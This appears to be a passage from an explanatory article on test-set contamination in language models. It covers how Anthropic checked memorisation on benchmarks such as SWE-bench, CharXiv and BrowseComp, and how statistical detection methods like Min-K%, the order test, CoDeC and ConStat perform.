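A Claude model compared each attempted solution with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. It looked for copied code where other approaches were possible and for comments with the same distinctive wording. It was told to ignore similarities that any competent solution would share. A separate rule flagged solutions whose comments largely matched those in the gold patch. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked suspicious, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

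No probability threshold for removing a task is obviously correct, so Anthropic repeated the calculation at thresholds across the whole range. The lower the threshold, the fainter the signs of memorisation needed to remove a task. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at every threshold, although the results became erratic when fewer than about 30 tasks were left.

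A threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The last column of the table subtracts those 3.5 points from the full lead. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the format to other programming languages.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead at 0.7, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
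| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is the better programmer. Memory alone could explain the remaining lead on SWE-bench Verified only if the model got at least 40 extra passes from remembered solutions that the check failed to detect. Anthropic also found similar gains on internal tests that it says are not in any training data.

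However, the sweep doesn't show what Mythos Preview would have scored without the leak. The following made-up example has 50 flagged tasks out of 500.

| | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tasks passed | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Other tasks passed | 420 of 450 | 375 of 450 |
| Score on all tasks | 93.6% | 81.0% |
| Score without flagged tasks | 93.3% | 83.3% |

Removing the flagged tasks narrows the lead from 12.6 points to 10.0 but barely changes the new model's own score. Memory could still have raised that score, because the old model's results suggest that the flagged tasks are harder than the rest. The new model passed 18 more of them than the old one. If it did so only because it remembered the fixes, it would have scored 90.0% without the leak, and the inflation is 3.6 points. If it worked out all the solutions itself, there is no inflation. The scores in the table are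 consistent with both explanations.

Anthropic's real results follow this pattern. As Anthropic raised the threshold and returned flagged tasks to the test, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly the same while the older models' fell. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve on their own.

Comparing solutions with the gold patch can also mislead in individual cases. A model might have memorised only the function name that the hidden tests require and written the rest itself, so its solution would look original. A solution can also look memorised when the model might have passed without recalling the gold patch. On one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch at the end and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

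Outsiders can repeat such an analysis only if the developer identifies the suspect tasks. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro and said in a footnote that the improvement over Opus 4.6 held after it excluded tasks with signs of memorisation. *incomparable swe bench pro scores*, a personal note, objects that Anthropic gave neither the list of excluded tasks nor the score without them. It also points out that OpenAI raised the issue when it released GPT-5.5 but didn't disclose whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs. A list of flagged tasks would let every developer score its models on the same remaining set.

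### Rewriting the items

For some tests, an evaluator can change an item so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Anthropic did this with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic had filtered out images that matched those in the test. But when it searched the training data for items with distinctive answers, it confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the data as text.

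Anthropic then rewrote 100 items by hand, trying to keep the difficulty about the same. For instance, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse on the new version. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on it, so Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have raised Mythos Preview's score much.

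The result makes a large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Mythos Preview scored about 86% on the whole benchmark without tools, and at that accuracy each version's score on 100 items has a standard error of about 3.5 points. All three models also scored higher on the rewritten items, which suggests that those items may have been slightly easier. If they were 5 points easier, and memory had raised the original score by 3 points, a model would score 2 points higher on the new version.

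Comparing the models would correct for a difference in difficulty only if some of them had not seen the original items, and nobody outside the companies knows whether that is true. Many changes affected only the question, so most of the charts probably stayed the same. A model that remembered a chart from its source paper could have an advantage on both versions.

### Bounding the effect, or omitting the score

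MMMU-Pro tests whether models can answer questions about images, many of which come from textbooks, university exams and quiz sites. Anthropic found a large fraction of the images in its training data. It could have rewritten the few chart questions, but these would not have represented the rest of the test, and most other questions had no obvious variant of equal difficulty. Since Anthropic couldn't estimate how much the contamination had affected the score, it left the score out of the system card.

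Omitting a score avoids publishing a number nobody can interpret, but it also lets a developer hide a poor result. Anthropic reduced that concern by naming the test and explaining why it omitted the score. A stronger safeguard would be to decide how much contamination is too much before seeing any scores.

For BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure information online, Anthropic published the score with an estimate of how much the model might have memorised. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. Without tools or time to reason, it still scored 24.0%, which seems high for questions meant to require a search. But some of its longer answers showed deduction from general knowledge. When Anthropic counted only answers of up to 5,000 tokens, the score was 15.1%, which it considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

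The possible inflation depends on what the model could have found by searching. Suppose it had memorised the answers to 15.1% of the questions and got all of those right. If they were no harder than the others, its score without the leak would be

(0.869 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) ≈ 84.6%

so the leak added about 2.3 points. If the model could not have found any of those answers by searching, the leak added the full 15.1 points. The limit is also not strict, because a model might fail to recall an answer immediately but recognise it when a search result reminds it.

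### What later Claude system cards changed

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic referred readers to its April method instead of describing a new one. It did change its description of SWE-bench Pro, writing that public leakage of solutions was "reduced". In April it had written that there was none, even though its own check had found signs of memorisation on that benchmark.

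The July card for Claude Opus 5 gives the 96.0% score on SWE-bench Verified in the text but not in the summary table. Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified from the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 but kept SWE-bench Pro, on which Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%. Neither card mentions a check for memorisation in its SWE-bench sections, so readers can't tell how the scores would change without the suspect tasks.

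These cards also include newer tests, such as ArXivMath, which takes its problems from recent mathematics papers. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the 49 problems from June 2026 because the model's knowledge ended in May. Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on the same problems, but its knowledge extends to June, and Anthropic says it did not check whether the training data included any of the papers. The problems had gone from a clean test to a possibly contaminated one in less than six weeks. A developer that relies on new items to avoid contamination has to replace them whenever a model's training data extends to their publication date.

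## Statistical tests for outsiders: 335 trials of contamination detection

Membership tests examine a model's response to a text for signs that the model was trained on it, even if the model doesn't recite it. Most need token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigns to each token in a text given the preceding tokens. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but the APIs of closed models often don't provide them.

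### The least likely words in a text

Training on a text usually raises the probability that the model assigns to it. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called Min-K%, whose score is the average of ln p over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability p. The assumption is that an unseen text contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer.

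The researchers set k to 20, so in a ten-token sentence only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the score is −5.8. If training has raised them to 0.05 and 0.1, it is −2.6. The evaluator treats texts that score above some threshold as seen in training.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA, a collection they built from 394 Wikipedia articles about events after the start of 2023, which the models could not have seen, and 394 much older articles, which the models had probably seen. The method's average AUC, the chance that a seen text scores higher than an unseen one, was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all the tokens and 0.5 for guessing. Longer texts were easier to classify.

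Chat messages are a poor fit for this test because many are short and ordinary. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training data. A message like "Can you make this a bit shorter?" contains nothing improbable, whether or not the model has seen it.

### How a comparison set from another date causes false alarms

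All the seen articles in WikiMIA are old and all the unseen ones are new, so a test can separate them without detecting any memorisation. A model that finished training in 2022 will assign a lower probability to the name of a politician who became known in 2023 than to the names in an older article, even if it never trained on that article.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured how much such differences reveal. A classifier that never queried the model under test separated WikiMIA's old articles from its new ones with about 86% accuracy. On two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, the same approach could not separate training documents from held-out ones (49% to 52%). In earlier research that Braun cites, Min-K% and similar tests did barely better than chance on fairer comparisons like these. In models that had trained on one or two planted copies of a test, Min-K% had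 an AUC of just under 0.5. Yet researchers still use WikiMIA to evaluate new scores. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, uses it alongside a collection based on the Pile.

Adding more items makes this kind of false alarm more likely. Suppose the suspect items score 0.1 standard deviations higher than the comparison items only because of their style. With 100 items in each set, a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.24, too high to suggest contamination. With 1,000 in each, the p-value is about 0.013, and the evaluator may conclude that the model trained on the suspect items.

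This problem can easily affect a test built from traffic. If an evaluator compares January's conversations, which may have leaked into the training data, with March's, which can't have, the March conversations will mention products and news that are missing from that data.

### Comparing the published order with shuffles

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for a comparison set by using the order of the items. A test file usually lists its items in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The evaluator joins the items into one long text, computes its probability under the model, and repeats this for m random shuffles of the same items. If b of the shuffles have a higher probability than the published order,

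p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order ranks above all 99 random shuffles, p = 1/100. If four shuffles rank above it, p = 5/100. For a model that never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first by chance 1% of the time. An evaluator who tests 100 clean models should therefore expect one of them to give p = 1/100.

With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/100, however strong the evidence. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into about 50 blocks of consecutive items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffles from that of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Suppose the differences average 2, with a standard deviation of 4. A difference of 2 in a single block could easily be chance,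 but that average across 50 blocks gives a p-value below 0.001. For one planted test, this version reached a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which would have taken roughly a hundred billion shuffles of the whole file.

To check the method, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The method detected every set with at least 10 copies in the training data, and some with only two copies. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

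The test assumes that the order of the items is arbitrary. If a file groups its questions by topic, one question may help predict the next, so even a model that was never trained on the file could assign the published order a higher probability. Authors can ensure that the order is arbitrary by shuffling the items at random before publication. Even then, as Braun points out, the test detects only a leak of the file as a whole. A model that learned the items one at a time from forum posts, or in a reworded form, should not assign the published order a higher probability.

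### Adding an example from the same test

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) describes a test called CoDeC that needs neither a published order nor a comparison set. The evaluator computes the average log-probability of an item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The score is the percentage of items for which adding the other item lowers this average. If the average falls for 170 of 200 items, the score is 85%.

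The idea is that an example from an unfamiliar test gives the model information about format and vocabulary that makes the next item easier to predict. A model already trained on the test gains little from the example, which may even disrupt its recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and report stable results with as few as 100 items.

CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. But the two groups also differed in date and type, since the unseen datasets were recent benchmarks, news and websites, while the training datasets were parts of large corpora. A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that training itself raises the score. After several models had trained on a dataset, their CoDeC scores for it rose above 90%.

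The score also rises for similar texts that the model has not seen. A model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also had a high score on others. An unseen dataset can score as high as 60% if its items are so varied that one gives the model no information about the next. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

### Comparing scores on two tests

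Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, test for inflated scores directly, without trying to establish what the model has seen. They compare its score on the suspect test with its score on a reference test, which can be a reworded version, a set of new items of the same kind, or a different test of the same skill. The two tests are rarely equally hard, so they also run about 20 other models on both and fit a curve H that predicts the suspect-test score from the reference-test score. The estimated inflation is

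δ = score on the suspect test − H(score on the reference test)

In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference test. Other models with that score would get about 37% on the suspect test, but this one gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

ConStat needs only scores, so it works on closed models. In an experiment with 61 models that had trained on test items or rewordings of them, it detected contamination in 60 by comparing their scores on the original test with their scores on new items. Its estimates of how much contamination had inflated the scores were also close to the true figures. Since all 61 models were contaminated, this result doesn't show how often ConStat raises false alarms.

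The public model Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on the mathematics test GSM8K, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that this score was inflated by about 8 points. The estimate is relative to the other models. If a leak raised every model's score by the same amount, the curve would include the increase and δ would be zero.

An unsuitable reference test can also cause a false alarm. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics test, Microsoft's small Phi-2 model appeared to have 39 points of inflation. They suspect the difference in format caused this, because models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but have to answer MathQA with a single token. This would have lowered Phi-2's MathQA score in particular, because its training emphasised reasoning.

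### What happened in 335 trials

In June 2026, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, reported how well three methods work on sets as small as a typical benchmark. They did not include the order test or ConStat. Besides CoDeC, they tested two methods that combine weak evidence from many items:

- LLM Dataset Inference calculates several membership scores for each item, including ones like Min-K%, and trains a simple classifier to combine them. A t-test then checks whether the suspect set looks more like training data than an unseen comparison set does.
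- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no comparison set exists. It trains a small language model on part of the suspect data and uses it to write artificial comparison texts. It then checks whether membership scores help distinguish the real texts from the artificial ones, beyond what the wording alone reveals.

The researchers used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Four were Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, three were OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, seven specialised in medicine, and eleven belonged to PLLuM, a Polish family. Many datasets come in a training split, which developers may train on, and a held-out test or validation split. In each trial, the researchers used a detection method to judge whether a model had been trained on a particular split, then compared the result with what they knew about the training data.

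The methods were right in 201 of the 335 trials (60%). The table shows the results for each method. Its last row shows how many trials someone would get right by always answering that the model had not trained on the data.

| Models and data | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
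| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |
| Always answering "not trained" | 96 of 144 | 28 of 47 | 96 of 144 |

Always answering "not trained" would have been right about 220 times, more often than the three methods together, though it would never find a leak. Only LLM Dataset Inference did better than this rule, and by a small margin. The count is a little too strict for CoDeC, because the study counts scores between 60% and 80% as failures when they are officially inconclusive.

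**Distribution shift**, a systematic difference between the suspect and comparison sets, caused false positives. LLM Dataset Inference worked well on the Pile, where the two splits are very similar. It also gave correct positive results for all three OLMo 2 models on GSM8K's training split, which they had trained on. But it gave false positives for the training splits of MMLU and DROP (a reading test), which none of the three had trained on. The likely reason is that each benchmark's splits differ in difficulty, style or construction. Because the method gave a positive result for every training split, its correct results on GSM8K are weak evidence that it detected training. It also gave false positives on alignment data for all five Polish base models.

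The main problem for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was small scale. Its language model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, so it wrote unconvincing comparison texts. A classifier that saw only the wording could distinguish real texts from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, which left little for the membership scores to add. When Zarzecki and colleagues used artificial texts from a generator trained on nearly all of the relevant data, the classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method got 23 of 32 trials right instead of 12. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator. On OLMo 2, the method got 13 of 15 trials right, only one more than it would have got by always answering "not trained".

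Limited data may also explain some of the leaks that LLM Dataset Inference missed. The Polish fine-tuning sets had only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples per split, and the method often failed to detect training on them. It also missed all seven medical models' training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

CoDeC failed for a different reason. On the Pile, it gave high scores to both the training and held-out splits, so it was right exactly half the time. In the MMLU fine-tuning test, scores also rose for unseen questions of the same kind. CoDeC can detect a model's familiarity with a type of text, but it can't identify which items the model trained on.

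Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and tuning the methods for each task might have improved the results. They also applied LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC to models whose training data is not public. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training split, and it had lower CoDeC scores than the others. They infer that Gemma 3 probably wasn't trained on that split, but this is weak evidence at best because the methods missed many known cases of contamination.

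### Probing the model's internal activity

An evaluator with a model's weights can look for memorisation in its internal activity, which might retain traces that don't affect the token probabilities. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish suspect items from reference items by the activity they cause. A probe will use any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to memorisation, such as date and style. Braun's August 2026 paper proposes controls for these.

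Braun measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, because differences in wording are already present when the text enters the model, while a memory of the item should appear in later layers. Braun also divides unseen reference items into two groups whose wording differs about as much as that of the suspect and reference sets, and repeats the measurement to estimate the change expected without memorisation. The difference between the two results is the evidence for contamination. The probe uses only activity from the question, since activity from the answer could reveal whether the item is easy for the model.

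Simpler controls failed in simulations. When Braun subtracted the accuracy of a classifier based on nuisance features alone, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on how many features that classifier used.

The full method found no contamination in any real model. It was inconclusive on WikiMIA, because the old and new articles were too easy to tell apart by their wording, and it found nothing in four comparisons on the Pile. The most revealing test used models that Oren and colleagues had trained on a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, with the rest of PIQA as an ideal reference set. Only one of four comparisons was significant (p = 0.0075), and it involved a model that had seen the items 7 times, not 50. Braun then found that the correction for wording varied more between random divisions than the chance variation the test allowed for. Including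 that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745.

The probe therefore seems less sensitive than the order test, which detected every set with at least 10 copies in Oren and colleagues' main experiment. The order test can use the sequence of the whole file, while the probe must detect each item separately.

### Selecting items with a statistical guarantee

Evaluators often want to keep the clean items and discard the rest, so they must decide about each item. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses conformal p-values to limit the expected share of false positives among the items labeled as training data. A conformal p-value depends on how an item's membership score ranks among the scores of calibration items whose status is known. If a suspect item looks more like training data than any of 99 unseen calibration items, its p-value is 1/100, as in the order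 test.

Testing hundreds of items produces some small p-values by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter than for a single item. Under the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an evaluator who tests 500 items and accepts 10% false identifications can select k items only if their p-values are all at most 0.1 × k/500. With 99 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the evaluator can select items only if at least 50 of them reach that minimum. With 999 calibration items, the minimum falls to 0.001 and five items are enough.

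A method can guarantee that at most 10% of the items it labels as leaked are labelled wrongly, and still leave contaminated items in the test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items leaked, and the method labels 50 as leaked, 5 of them wrongly. This meets the guarantee, but after those 50 are removed, 155 of the remaining 950 items (16%) are still contaminated.

Selecting a clean test requires the opposite guarantee, a limit on the share of leaked items among those the evaluator keeps. Calibration then requires items that the model is known to have seen, which are hard to find for a closed model. Comparing several models is also difficult, because selecting items separately for each model would produce different tests. Keeping only the items common to every selection can break the guarantee. If 10 of the 100 items selected for one model are contaminated, and the common set contains 50 items including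 those 10, the contaminated share rises from 10% to 20%. A fair comparison needs a procedure that selects one shared set and limits the contaminated share for every model.

Either guarantee holds only if the calibration items resemble the test items in everything except exposure. Calibration items from a later date can therefore invalidate the guarantee, just as they cause false alarms in other tests. If the membership score is barely better than chance, the guarantee may still hold, but the method will select few items or none.

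### Tests for private traffic and probes

A set built from private traffic or red-team probes has no published order. Its author can shuffle the items at random and keep that order in every copy. The order test could then reveal that a developer had trained on the whole file. It would probably miss a leak through an API, because the API receives the items as separate requests.

Min-K% is unsuitable for judging single messages. CoDeC works with small sets, but a varied sample of traffic could get a fairly high score without any leak, and a model that trained on similar conversations could get a very high one. CoDeC is mainly useful for spotting a model that scores far above others.

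The most promising approach is to create a good comparison set in advance, as Braun recommends to benchmark authors. Before using any items, the evaluator deletes near-duplicates and holds back a random half. The two halves then differ in date, style and difficulty only by chance, which removes the main cause of false alarms in LLM Dataset Inference.

Detecting a leak this way may still take many items. If the membership scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the 5% level requires about 100 items in each half when the AUC is 0.60, and about 2,500 when it is 0.52.

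For a closed model that provides only replies, the evaluator can compare scores on the two halves, as in ConStat. Random halves should be about equally hard, so the comparison doesn't need a curve from other models. If each half contains 500 probes and about 20% of them succeed, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A success rate 6 points lower on the exposed half would then be fairly strong evidence that the leak had distorted the result. Each use discloses items to the provider, so the evaluator should use the reserve a portion at a time.

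This comparison can't detect a leak that improves both halves equally, as training on duplicates of murder mysteries did for Olmo 3. It also doesn't work for failures in ordinary traffic that are too rare to appear in either half.
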